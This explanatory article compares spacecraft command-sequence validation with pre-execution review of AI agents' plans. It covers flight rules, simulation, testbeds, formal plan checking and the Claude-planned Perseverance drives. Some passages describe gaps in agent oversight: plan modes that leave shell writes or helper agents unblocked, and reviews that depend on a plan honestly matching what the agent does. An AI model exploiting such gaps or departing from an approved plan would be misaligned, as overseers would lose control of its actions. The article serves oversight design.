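# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it runs: lessons from spacecraft command validation

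## Command sequences, agent plans and when each can be checked

In plan review, people or software check a plan before its first step runs. Spacecraft operators depend on it because a bad command to a distant spacecraft may do irreversible harm. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue tasks, can now also show a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. But while a spacecraft runs the same file its reviewers read, an agent's plan may be only a few paragraphs describing what it intends to do.

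### Why spacecraft take their commands in batches

A command is a single instruction to a spacecraft, for example to switch on a heater or point a camera. It travels by radio at the speed of light. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the one-way delay as 1.3 seconds to the Moon, 3 to 22 minutes to Mars and a little over four hours to Neptune. EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 the Voyager 1 probe passed one light-day from Earth, the distance light travels in a day. So its operators now wait two days for the first sign of what a command did.

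Contact is also scarce. NASA's distant missions have to reserve time on the Deep Space Network, a set of giant antennas in California, Australia and Spain. According to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, engineers for the Mars rover Perseverance work out exactly when to send each set of commands, so that the signal arrives when the rover has woken up and turned its antenna towards Earth. *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars* (Gladden and Waggoner, 2025) notes that a lander on Mars usually has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day.

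A faulty command can end a mission. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, according to NASA, a faulty command from Earth cut off its communications on 11 November 1982. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, spent months sending commands based on studies of what might have failed. In April 1983 they concluded that they could not restore contact (JPL, *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, 1983).

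Operators write a command sequence, a file of commands that run in order or at set times without further instructions from Earth. The spacecraft stores the file in memory and starts many of the commands at given counts of an onboard clock. According to *Chapter 15* of NASA's online primer on space flight, a sequence for the quiet months between planets may last for weeks or longer, while a much more complex one for the closest part of a flyby can finish in hours.

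A command sequence goes through a long process of debate, checking and simulation before uplink, when operators send it from Earth to the spacecraft. Operators also send commands in near real time when something new comes up or when they find an error in the stored sequence. NASA considers these commands typically riskier. Someone can pick the wrong file from a set with similar names, or make a mistake while building a file in a hurry. Some missions let controllers type commands straight into the uplink system, but others forbid it because a single unnoticed typing error might cause trouble.

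A flight rule is a written restriction on how operators may use a particular spacecraft. Many checks on command files have the form "Don't execute command X in condition Y", according to *Command Errors*, a set of notes on Matt Dailis's website. Finding command X in a file is trivial, but determining whether condition Y holds can be anything from straightforward to impossible, since Y may concern the state of a machine that nobody can inspect.

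Fault protection is onboard software that detects trouble and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. It is needed because, with the same delays, it may be too late to respond by the time anyone on Earth sees a problem. NASA's *Chapter 11*, from the same primer, gives the example of a command-loss timer. Every command from Earth resets the timer to, say, a week. If it reaches zero, the software treats the receiver or something connected to it as failed and switches to backup hardware. Fault protection guards against equipment problems more than against mistaken commands. *Command Errors* lists mistakes that it cannot help with, among them wrong inputs to a manoeuvre, wrong observation times and the accidental deletion of a sequence. Fault protection may miss a photograph taken an hour late, for example, because every voltage and temperature on board may look normal.

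### Agents, tool calls and plan modes

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with a set of tools and an environment, such as a database, that the tools can read or change. A tool call is one action by the agent, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model receives the result of each call and uses it to choose the next one.

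In ReAct (for "reason and act"), one of the most common agent designs, the model decides one step at a time, so a reviewer could inspect only the next call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts this with Plan-then-Execute, in which a planner writes out all the steps and an executor carries them out. A designer can add a verifier, which may be a person, a second model or a rule-based program, to inspect the plan before the executor starts. This is the closest that agent design comes to mission operations. It is less flexible than ReAct, because a ReAct agent can adjust at once to a surprising result, whereas a Plan-then-Execute agent can't correct a flawed plan unless the designer has also provided a way to replan.

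Coding agents have a version of this called "plan mode". In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user turns it on with a keystroke or by starting a request with "/plan". The agent then reads files, runs shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) to explore the project, and writes a plan. It cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether. The user can also rewrite the plan or ask the agent to keep planning. Approval ends plan mode, and the user then chooses whether to approve each edit by hand or let the agent continue in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews its actions and the user sees few prompts.

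Other companies' tools follow much the same steps. The agent in Cursor's *Plan Mode* asks clarifying questions, studies the code and produces a plan that the user can edit before clicking to build it. Google's Gemini CLI also asks questions first. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes its plan mode as read-only, meaning the agent can search code and read documentation but cannot modify any file except its own plans. OpenAI's Codex has a read-only setting that users can switch to for the same purpose.

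An agent in plan mode is already making tool calls, though, because it has to gather information before it can plan. How harmless these calls are depends on what the mode blocks. According to *Plan Mode*, xAI's documentation for its coding agent, the mode blocks the editing tools but not the shell, which can also write to files. The block also doesn't apply to helper agents that the main agent starts. A user of such a tool may therefore be approving a plan after some changes have already been made.

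### Exact lists, branches and sketches

All of these documents go by the name of plan, but they differ a great deal in how much they settle.

The usual spacecraft sequence is an exact list, so anyone who reads it knows what will run and when. In two entries NASA reproduces from the Cassini probe's schedule for late 2000, when it was passing Jupiter, both cameras start at count 1354282800:204 of the spacecraft clock and an ultraviolet instrument starts at 1354282800:207, within the same second. Because such a list cannot react to events, its writers have traditionally assumed the worst case for every action, meaning the longest duration or the poorest performance. *Command Errors* notes that most actions go close to the best case, so the spacecraft wastes the time left over.

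A plan with branches specifies what to do in each of several situations. He et al. give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives the request "Cancel reservation RES123". The agent plans to look up the reservation and work out how many hours have passed since the booking, then cancel if the answer is 24 or fewer and refuse otherwise. The plan specifies every tool call the agent might make, but which calls it makes depends on when the booking was made.

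A plan sketched in prose leaves much more undecided. A coding agent might propose, "Move the customer records to the new database, update the code that reads them, and make sure the tests still pass." This doesn't specify which commands will move the records, whether the old copy will survive, or what the agent will do if the tests fail. Even a plan several pages long can leave choices like these to the agent.

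*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), each a definite use of one of the agent's tools. The plan satisfies a safety property if the run it produces does. By that definition, an exact list of actions produces a single run, so the checker has only that run to clear. A plan with branches can produce many runs, all of which the checker has to clear, and ten yes-or-no branch points in a row allow up to 1,024 of them. A sketch has no definite set of runs to check until someone fills in the actions, and the agent usually does that after approval.

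### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking whether a plan meets its stated rules, and validation, which is checking whether it does what the people behind it wanted.

The faulty airline plan above shows the difference. The airline's policy requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling, that the customer has not already taken any of the flights, but the plan omits this step. Verification can find the omission without information about why the customer called. If the planner added the step, the plan would obey every rule and pass verification, but it would still be the wrong plan if the customer only wanted to move the trip to another day.

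Validation is harder to automate. *Command Errors* argues that no fixed set of checks can establish that a command file matches its author's intent. The author usually has to run the file where mistakes do little harm, such as on a simulator, and judge whether the result is what they intended. He et al. make a similar distinction when they score agents. An execution counts as successful only if it follows the rules and leaves the database in the state the task required.

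### Before, during and after

Dantas and colleagues found 15 studies of checks made before execution, 8 of checks made at each action and 6 of checks made afterwards. The other 9 studies had no particular moment for the check.

If reviewers reject a plan before it runs, they lose only time. Checking at this stage requires the complete plan, something to judge it against, and a good forecast of the conditions it will meet. The eleventh revision of JPL's *Design Principles* (2025) requires the designers of a command sequence either to know the spacecraft's state explicitly or to have the sequence establish it. They must also leave margins in power, temperature, memory and timing in case the forecast is somewhat off. AI agents often have no complete plan to check. Most of the pre-execution methods in the survey need a finite workflow specified in advance, but most deployed agents make up their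 plans as they go.

A run-time check examines a single action just before the agent takes it. It needs no complete plan and much less forecasting, because it works with the actual command and the results so far. It does need a point of control between the agent's decision and the effect, and it must be quick enough not to stall the work. It cannot assess steps that the agent has not yet produced. On a distant spacecraft, the signal delay prevents a person from doing this check. Onboard software does part of it by rejecting invalid commands and through fault protection.

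Checking afterwards requires a full record of what happened, and it prevents harm only if someone can still reverse the effects. Changes to source code can often be reversed. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files without asking, which Anthropic suggests for users who would rather review the changes afterwards. Spacecraft controllers compare incoming data with a list of expected events made from the command sequence. If the radio signal disappears, they can check the list to see whether the spacecraft was due to turn away from Earth then. For Viking 1, a check afterwards could at best explain the loss.

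### Three views and four questions

People who want to make agents safer disagree about which of these checks to rely on most. Some would follow mission operations and check the whole plan first, with rules, simulations and human judgement, letting nothing run until it passes. Others draw on formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. They want a proof that every run the plan allows will obey the rules, given a model of what each action does. A third group thinks agents improvise too much for either approach and would check each action as the agent takes it. The approaches can be combined, as when He and colleagues try to prove a plan correct before the first tool call and then check every call. But a designer with limited time and attention still has to decide which checks to rely on.

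That decision depends on four questions. One is whether the rules and models cover the hazards. A proof is only as reliable as the model it uses, and a run-time check catches a problem only if a rule covers it. Another is whether the approved plan is what runs, which is nearly certain for a command file but much less so for a plan sketched in prose. This second question matters a good deal for the first two views and hardly at all for the third.

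It is also an open question whether reviewers find the faults that are visible in a plan. The case for checking whole plans relies heavily on people, and increasingly on other models, to find them. A plan also may not make its purpose clear, since steps that are each permissible can add up to something nobody would have approved. A check on single actions has little chance of catching this. A reviewer with the whole plan has a better chance, provided the plan is an honest account of what the agent will do.

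## Checking the whole plan first, as mission operations does

Checking the whole plan first lets a team put the command file through several kinds of checks, which catch different faults, before the spacecraft runs any of it. A program that reads the file can find a misspelt command but not a battery that will run low in the afternoon. A simulation can find the low battery, but not that the scientists wanted a different rock. So spacecraft teams put the same file through a series of checks, starting with quick, narrow ones and ending with review by people.

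Checking the whole plan first delays a mission less than one might expect. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes JPL teams preparing and validating the next day's commands during the spacecraft's night, when a solar-powered rover would be doing little anyway.

This example plan covers one sol, or Martian day. A solar-powered rover like Spirit or Opportunity, the twins that landed in 2004, is to warm up its motors, grind the surface off a rock, photograph the fresh patch and drive 50 metres to its next target. The plan is made up, but the checks are real and come from several JPL missions, which don't all use the same tools.

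### Spelling and arguments

*Command Errors* recommends running the quickest checks on every file, as early as possible. These compare each line with the mission's list of commands. The command must exist, be approved for use by the mission, and have the right number of arguments (the values that follow a command, such as a distance), each of the right type and within its permitted range. A drive command would fail if it had no distance, if the distance were "fifty" where the software expects a number, or if it were 5,000 metres where the limit is 200. These checks are rarely wrong, but they look at one line at a time, so they would pass a 50-metre drive towards a cliff.

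Better tools have made some of these mistakes rare. *Remotely Controlled Mobility*, by Townsend and Maimone, reports that in 2004 JPL's rover drivers wrote drive sequences of hundreds of commands by hand. By 2021 they could sketch a route on screen, and software updated the commands in less than a second after each change. Nobody edited those commands by hand. This removes most typing errors, though a driver can still sketch a bad route.

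### Flight rules

Operations teams use flight rules to check commands against each other and against the state of the spacecraft. Most of these rules exist because something about the spacecraft is faulty or odd. JPL's *FRESH*, which documents a program for checking flight rules, traces them to problems that engineers found in development but did not fully fix before launch, design quirks they decided to accept, and other known ways they don't want to operate the spacecraft. A few rules exist only to keep operations efficient.

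Hayden and Tumer list several rules from Spirit and Opportunity. One is "if a drive command is detected, ensure warmup heaters are turned on". Motors and gearboxes on Mars get very cold overnight, and the team warmed them to −55°C so that they would work within their specifications. Driving without the heaters would have slowed the wheel motors but not damaged them.

Another rule forbade the use of science instruments "during RAT operations". The RAT, or Rock Abrasion Tool, was the rover's grinder, and its dust could settle on the cameras and spectrometers, so they had to stay stowed or covered until it had finished. The rules also required the battery's charge to stay at or above 40% until day 30 on the surface and 20% after that. These limits allowed for uncertainty about how much dust would hang in the air or collect on the solar panels.

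JPL finds that a program can check nearly every flight rule, at least in part, by matching it to one of three patterns:

- Don't send command X in condition Y. The heater rule fits this pattern, since it amounts to not driving while the heaters are off.
- Don't send command X with particular arguments in condition Y. A rule might allow short drives on a steep slope but not long ones.
- Don't send command X within so many seconds of command Z, in condition Y. A rule might keep a camera's dust cover shut for ten minutes after grinding.

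People tire quickly when searching for commands and arguments, so that search is best left to a program. Checking the conditions is harder to automate, but people on the team can often do it at once because they know whether the spacecraft is in safe mode or whether something strange happened that day.

FRESH (Flight Rule Evaluation Script Helper) divides the work accordingly. A mission has hundreds to thousands of flight rules, too many for people to go through in the time they have to plan a day's commands. If a file contains no grinding command, FRESH can clear every rule about when not to grind, without anyone having to consider the conditions in those rules. According to JPL, often only 20 to 50 rules out of thousands remain for people to judge. JPL gives no figure for how often FRESH clears a rule that the file breaks. The program supports Europa Clipper, a probe on its way to Jupiter,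 and the radar satellite NISAR, and there is a prototype for Perseverance.

A checker like this needs a third possible result besides pass and fail. Suppose the drive command is in one sequence and the heater command is in another that runs alongside it. FRESH does not simulate anything and reads the times in only one sequence at a time, so it cannot tell whether the heaters will be on. Passing the file would hide the fact that nobody had checked the rule, but failing it would raise a false alarm on almost every day that the rover drove, and operators who see many false alarms tend to start dismissing them. *Command Errors* therefore requires an indefinite result, which records that the file contains command X but that the checker could not check condition Y. A person or another tool then has to follow it up. The 20 to 50 rules that FRESH leaves for people to check are in effect a list of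 such results.

### Simulation

No command in the file sets the battery's charge, so searching the commands can't show whether they follow the battery rule. To check that, the team has to work out how the commands will affect the spacecraft over time.

In *SEQ_GEN*, Salcedo and Starbird describe a JPL program from the 1990s that checks a whole plan before it runs, intended for missions including Mars Pathfinder and Cassini. Engineers on each mission supply a model that defines variables, such as the power in use or the position of a switch, and how each command changes them. SEQ_GEN goes through the commands in time order and updates the variables at each one. A command's effect can depend on the spacecraft's state just before it, and can be delayed. The program warns the user whenever a variable leaves its allowed range.

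Say the rover in the example is past day 30 and begins the morning with its battery at 60%. Net of solar charging, warming up uses 8 percentage points, grinding and photography use 20, and the drive uses 15. That leaves the battery at 17%, below the minimum of 20%, although every command is valid and the heaters, grinder and cameras all run in the right order. The planner might shorten the drive or move it to a sunnier hour. SEQ_GEN recalculates everything after each edit, so the planner can try several versions in a few minutes.

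It also has eight built-in types of rule about how conditions change over time. A mission can use them to forbid a condition, to limit how long it lasts or how often it occurs, or to require that another state has lasted long enough first. The last type suits the heaters. A static check may find a heater command ahead of the drive command, but the simulation can also show that they are only five minutes apart when the motors need twenty.

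SEQ_GEN can also read forecasts of when each Deep Space Network antenna will have the spacecraft in view and when a planet will block the signal. Hayden and Tumer mention a less obvious timing hazard on Spirit and Opportunity. Each rover's clock drifted, and if a command arrived after its scheduled time by that clock, the rover would run it at once. A batch of late commands could have run together.

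A command sequence can call other sequences, and many early simulations ran as if these were already in the spacecraft's memory. *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling* (Khan, Lever and colleagues, 2021) reports that InSight, a lander that studied the interior of Mars, was the first JPL mission to model the uplink as well. Its simulation loaded and deleted each file when the lander would. This could reveal, for example, that a plan called a sequence that an earlier plan had deleted, even though the call would pass a static check.

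All these models describe what engineers believe the commands do. JPL also runs its rovers' commands through a detailed simulation of the flight software, the program that controls the rover. Townsend and Maimone explain that operators start the simulation from the state they expect the rover to be in when the drive begins. It flags any command the software could not carry out in that state, so operators can correct the sequence before finalising it.

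Terrain is harder to model than software. In the early years, rovers often slipped or sank unexpectedly. Opportunity got stuck in 2005 with its wheels 80% buried, and they turned but barely moved it. Since then, when a rover reaches a kind of surface that no rover has driven on, operators have made short test drives onto it before crossing. With more experience, they can recognise many types of ground from orbit and predict how the wheels will behave there.

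### Testbeds

The Curiosity rover's operations team uses a separate process for activities that its simulators don't cover well enough. Denison and Maimone explain in *Improving Sequence Traceability During Testing and Review for the Mars Science Laboratory* that the team plans simpler, less risky activities within one shift because it fully trusts its tools to check and simulate them. New or complicated activities, such as a new way of drilling, go to a testbed, a working copy of rover hardware on Earth. Testing there can show that commands that work in a model fail on actual equipment.

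This is slow, and much of it takes several rounds. The team first agrees on the outline of the activity and on which testbed would be realistic enough. It then designs and documents the activity and writes the sequences and a test procedure. After the test, the person leading the activity analyses the data and annotates it for reviewers. The engineering team then holds an internal review, and complex activities may also need approval from the mission manager and the project manager.

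Under the JPL practice that Hayden and Tumer describe, even one command that doesn't normally belong to a standard sequence makes that part of the sequence non-standard. The team then has to run that part on the testbed before uplink, unless the team has already validated it.

No testbed is an exact copy of the rover on Mars, however. Curiosity draws its power from the heat of decaying plutonium and the testbed doesn't, so the team has to test one sequence, which sets power values after drilling, with different numbers from those it uses on Mars. Some branches are also hard to trigger. One drilling sequence reduces the force of the drill's hammering if the bit sinks into the rock too fast. The engineers could not reliably supply a rock that would cause this, so they read the sequence through in front of the reviewers instead. Denison and Maimone say that the team allows a read-through in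 place of a test only for sequences that are simple, inspectable and similar to commands that have already worked.

### Human review and reuse

A planning session for one to three sols on Curiosity takes six to eight hours. According to Denison and Maimone, an average plan uses 98 sequences, 36 of them unique to that plan. During a drilling attempt on sol 3512 that lasted an hour and 45 minutes, 76 different sequences issued more than 7,500 commands. A reviewer who gave each command ten seconds would need almost 21 hours. InSight's simulator also produced too much output for anyone to review in full, so Khan and colleagues describe summaries that let operators quickly judge whether the commands were valid.

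People therefore work mostly on questions the software has left open. They go through the remaining flight rules and compare the simulated behaviour with what they wanted. In the example, the grinding command may have valid coordinates, respect every rule and leave plenty of charge in the battery, but aim at a rock that the scientists rejected that morning, a mistake that only someone who knows about their decision will notice.

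The work of several teams also has to fit together. *Command Errors* describes how the teams first agree on a skeleton for the plan, which might set where the spacecraft will point at each time or how much power each team may use. Each team can then write its own commands, which are unlikely to clash if every team keeps to the skeleton. Software usually doesn't enforce the skeleton, so the teams still check the combined result. They may also have to change an approved file, for example when a new forecast of the spacecraft's state arrives. A careful author writes the file so that the most likely changes affect only a few lines, so reviewers know where to look.

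Hayden and Tumer describe a more extensive process at JPL for events that a mission must get right, such as entering orbit. The team works out what could fail and prepares contingency plans. It runs the sequence on a testbed under normal and abnormal conditions, reviews it internally, and then walks outside reviewers through it. The operations team's manager approves the sequence and any waivers of flight rules.

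A team could hardly check every file this thoroughly each day, so it reuses files that have already been checked. By Denison and Maimone's figures, 62 of the 98 sequences in an average Curiosity plan are not unique to that plan. For example, the sequence that takes pictures after a drive can stay on board, and a higher-level sequence can call it whenever the rover has finished driving. The picture sequence cannot contain fixed clock times, because each run starts at a different time.

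But the original check covered only certain conditions. The same file may be safe with the arm stowed and the battery nearly full, and unsafe otherwise. *Command Errors* therefore recommends that every approval describe the conditions in which the file is safe or unsafe to use. The software that interprets an unchanged file can also change. Curiosity's team had to replace several of its reusable drilling sequences to make them compatible with flight software that it installed in April 2023.

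After the managers approve the plan, software translates the sequences into binary and the Deep Space Network sends them to Curiosity, usually in the Martian morning. The rover's radio card checks that each block of data is intact and meant for this spacecraft. The flight software then runs its own check before storing the file, and reports a checksum, a short code computed from the commands it received.

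### Approving limits instead of steps

A rover does some things that are not in the file. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav, software that photographs the ground as the rover rolls, maps the hazards and steers between waypoints. Planners on Earth select the waypoints, which are fixed spots along a route, and mark "keep-in zones" that AutoNav must stay inside. So a reviewer approves the waypoints and the zones, but nobody on Earth sees the exact path until the drive is over.

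Perseverance also makes some of its own scheduling decisions. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe an onboard planner that cuts wasted time and energy by adjusting the schedule on the spot. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software, which Perseverance received in late 2023, has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%.

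*Command Errors* argues that when a spacecraft makes more of its own choices, its onboard checks take over some of the responsibility for its safety, but the team on Earth remains wholly responsible for making sure it does what the operators intend. Before uplink, the team would need to simulate a representative range of the choices the spacecraft might make, in different surroundings, and estimate how likely it is to behave as they want.

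Some onboard checks are simple. A 2001 design for Spirit and Opportunity, which Hayden and Tumer reproduce, has a table that gives a response for each pair of activities that might overlap. For instance, if a request to grind arrives while the rover is driving, the software rejects it and blocks it from running later.

### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, engineers at JPL had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the route portion of Perseverance's plans for two sols, then put the routes through their usual checks. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The engineers worked in Claude Code and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

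Claude worked from high-resolution images of the crater rim from NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and from elevation maps that showed the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path around the hazards. It built the path from ten-metre segments (human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart), then critiqued its draft and revised the waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity, so JPL could check them with its existing tools.

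The engineers ran the commands through JPL's digital twin of Perseverance, a detailed software simulation of that particular rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The 500,000 figure counts the variables checked, so we can't tell from it how many different versions of the drive the engineers tried. A simulation based only on the orbital maps would also miss any hazard too small to appear on them.

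The rover drivers made only minor changes when they reviewed the route. Anthropic describes one of them, at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's own cameras, which showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit did, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

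JPL also says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That describes Claude's draft better than the route the rover drove. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the caption to a map of the second drive, says the rover drivers determined the first stretch themselves, using pictures of the ground ahead.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, the second drive taking two and a half hours. Neither distance was exceptional, as the rover has driven up to 412 metres in one sol. AutoNav was also running. The map shows Claude's route and the rover's actual track as separate lines, along with the keep-in zones. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths that the rover's software compared from moment to moment.

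The drives show that a language model can produce a plan in a form mission operations can check, and that the plan can pass review with few changes. They also illustrate why a person should be part of the review. The drivers improved the route because they had pictures the planner lacked, and a second model with the same orbital images as Claude would probably not have seen the ripples any better.

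The two drives are very limited evidence of how reliably Claude plans routes. If each drive had a 50% chance of going wrong, both would still succeed one time in four. The result also came from a combination of Claude's waypoints, the drivers' changes, the simulation and a rover that can steer around obstacles, so it doesn't show whether the original route would have been safe. The accounts from JPL, Anthropic and NASA don't mention any earlier drafts that failed the simulation, or a human plan for the same ground to compare with Claude's. They also don't mention anyone planting a bad waypoint to see whether the checks would catch it, so the drives are weak evidence about the checks as well.

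The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time they spend planning a route. The estimate covers only writing the plan, so the simulation and the drivers' review would still take as long as before unless the team decided that Claude's routes needed less of either, and two drives are not much evidence that they do.

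## Proving that a plan is correct against a model

JPL's simulation of Claude's drives could test only the versions of each drive that the engineers chose to run, whereas a proof covers every case that a model allows. Suppose a rover's battery may start the day with 60 to 80 watt-hours (Wh), and a drive may use 20 to 30 Wh. A thousand simulations would test a thousand combinations of these values. But a higher starting charge or a drive that uses less energy can only leave more in the battery, so a proof needs to check only the lowest charge and the highest use. Subtracting 30 from 60 leaves 30 Wh, and no combination can end lower.

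Most proofs about spacecraft are longer than that, so engineers leave most of the work to programs. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues) compares two ways of testing an automatic planner at JPL. The usual way is for people to read about 100 of its plans, looking for bad ones. The other is for a program to search billions of possible plans for one that breaks a stated rule.

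### Planning models and valid plans

A planning model precisely describes the world in which a plan will run. A state gives the facts that matter at one moment, such as the charge in the battery and whether the motors are warm. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the action starts, and an effect, which is the change it makes to the state. The goal is a condition that must be true at the end.

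A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is valid if it can run from start to finish in the model and reaches the goal. Let s₀ be the initial state and sᵢ the state that results from applying the effect of aᵢ to sᵢ₋₁. The plan is valid if every sᵢ₋₁ satisfies the precondition of aᵢ and the final state sₙ satisfies the goal. Standing rules, such as a minimum battery charge, are extra conditions that every state must satisfy.

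The definition translates almost directly into an algorithm:

1. Set the current state to the initial state.
2. Take the next action and test its precondition in the current state. If it is false, reject the plan.
3. Apply the action's effect to get the new current state. If that state breaks a standing rule, reject the plan.
4. Go back to step 2 until no actions remain, then accept the plan if the goal is true.

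Checking a plan of 20 actions takes 20 rounds of this. Finding such a plan is usually far harder. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of that length. Good planners skip nearly all of them, but no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case. A short, simple checker can therefore vet the work of a planner too complicated for anyone to prove correct. Researchers have also tried this with language models as the planners.

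When the plan is an exact list of actions and the model contains no uncertainty, only one run is possible. Simulating that run is also a proof, so the algorithm above does much the same job as JPL's SEQ_GEN. A proof covers more than a simulation only when the model allows several runs, either because the plan branches or because an action's duration or the machine's starting state isn't known exactly.

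### A rover's energy budget

A rover has 60 Wh in a battery that holds 100, and the charge must never fall below 30. Heating the motors uses 20 Wh and driving to the target uses 25. Recharging by 30 Wh takes 36 minutes. Driving must also start within 20 minutes after heating ends, before the motors cool.

| Plan | Charge in Wh, from the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat, drive | 60, 40, 15 | Breaks the energy rule |
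| Heat, recharge, drive | 60, 40, 70, 45 | Breaks the 20-minute rule |
| Recharge, heat, drive | 60, 90, 70, 45 | Valid |
| Recharge, heat, drive, but the drive takes twice as long | 60, 90, 70, 20 | Breaks the energy rule |

The first plan fails at its last step. Adding a recharge in the middle fixes the energy budget, but the motors then wait 36 minutes before the drive, which breaks the other rule. The checker has to recheck every rule after each edit, because if it rechecked only the energy rule, it would accept this plan. Recharging first satisfies both rules and leaves 45 Wh.

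In the last row, the plan is the same, but soft sand makes the drive take twice as long as in the model. The rover uses 50 Wh instead of 25 and finishes with 20 Wh. The checker's result was still correct, because the plan was valid in a model where every drive uses 25 Wh.

The engineers could model the uncertainty by letting a drive use anything from 25 to 50 Wh. The rover would then need 100 Wh before it heats the motors and 80 Wh when it starts driving. It would have to recharge by 40 Wh, which takes 48 minutes at the same rate. It would finish with 30 Wh after the worst drive and 55 Wh after an ordinary one, so the extra 12 minutes of charging would be unnecessary on most days. If a drive could use up to 75 Wh, no plan would be valid, because even a full battery would be down to 5 Wh by the end.

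### VAL and continuous change

Since 1998, researchers in automated planning have written many of their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program that takes a PDDL model, an initial state, a goal and a plan, and checks whether the plan is valid. The third International Planning Competition, in 2002, used VAL to check several thousand plans from the entrants' programs.

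A competition needs a common checker partly because researchers can interpret PDDL's more complicated features differently. A planner's designers may prove that it produces only valid plans, but Howey and colleagues point out that such a proof depends on how the designers interpret the language. Anyone can run a doubtful plan through VAL without studying the formal definition, which few people read in full detail.

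The algorithm above treats actions as instantaneous, but driving takes time. In PDDL, an action with a duration can have conditions at its start, conditions at its end, and invariants, which must hold throughout. VAL splits each such action into a start event and an end event, and tests the invariants whenever something else in the plan changes the state between those events. If two events happen at the same moment, VAL also checks that neither interferes with the other's preconditions or effects.

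This isn't enough for a battery, whose charge changes continuously. VAL can express such an invariant as a function of time that has to stay above zero. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at time 0 and 73 at time 3, so a checker that tested only those two times would accept it, even though it equals −1 at time 1. VAL instead looks for the function's roots, the times when it equals zero, because its sign can change only there.

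To get the function, VAL has to compute how the quantities change. When several actions affect one quantity, VAL adds up their rates. For example, if solar panels supply 50 watts to a battery while a heater draws 40, the net rate is 10 watts. One rate can also depend on another changing quantity, as a car's distance depends on its speed and its speed on its acceleration. This gives a system of differential equations, which may be very hard or impossible to solve exactly.

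VAL therefore accepts only some systems. Howey and colleagues prove that every quantity is a polynomial in time if no quantity's rate of change depends on that quantity, even indirectly, and no rate involves dividing by a changing quantity. VAL handles polynomials and some exponential functions, and it solves certain other equations numerically. Numerical solutions are approximate, so when a plan only just clears the limit, the result is less certain than it would be with an exact formula.

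*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) later presented PDDL+, a language for models that mix sudden and gradual change. The paper defines the language's meaning through hybrid automata, which are state machines whose quantities change continuously between jumps from one state to another.

The demanding test for VAL was Beagle 2, a small British-built lander that was due to reach Mars on 25 December 2003. The landing failed, but a project funded by the European Space Agency kept using the lander's operations as a test case. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a model with nearly 70 actions. The lander was designed to work so close to its power limits that a model that changed the battery charge in a few large steps would have been too crude.

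In one example, a person writes a plan to examine a rock called "peanuts" with a camera and then a microscope, both on the lander's arm. VAL rejects the plan because it never focuses the microscope or moves it to the rock. Only one action in the model can focus the microscope, so the software adds that action, along with an arm movement. But the new movement would start shortly before the camera takes its picture and continue during it, when the arm must keep still. The software moves the picture 99 seconds earlier and delays the arm movement and everything after it by 66 seconds. VAL then accepts the plan.

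The person can accept, change or refuse each repair, which is useful because finding a repair can, in the worst case, be as hard as writing the plan from scratch. VAL can always list the conditions that failed, but there may be many ways to meet them, and each may cause another condition to fail. Howey and colleagues contrast VAL with MAPGEN, which planners used for Spirit and Opportunity. MAPGEN relied on a separate power model that was very accurate but opaque to the planning software, so it was hard to predict which change would bring a plan back within its power limits.

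### Plans with flexible timing

A timetable with exact times depends on accurate estimates of how long tasks take. A flexible plan gives ranges instead, and onboard software picks the actual times as the plan runs. *An executable semantics of flexible plans in terms of timed game automata* considers two sources of uncertainty: parts of the system that depend on the outside environment, and tasks whose duration can't be predicted exactly. Checking a flexible plan means determining whether the software can always choose times that follow the rules.

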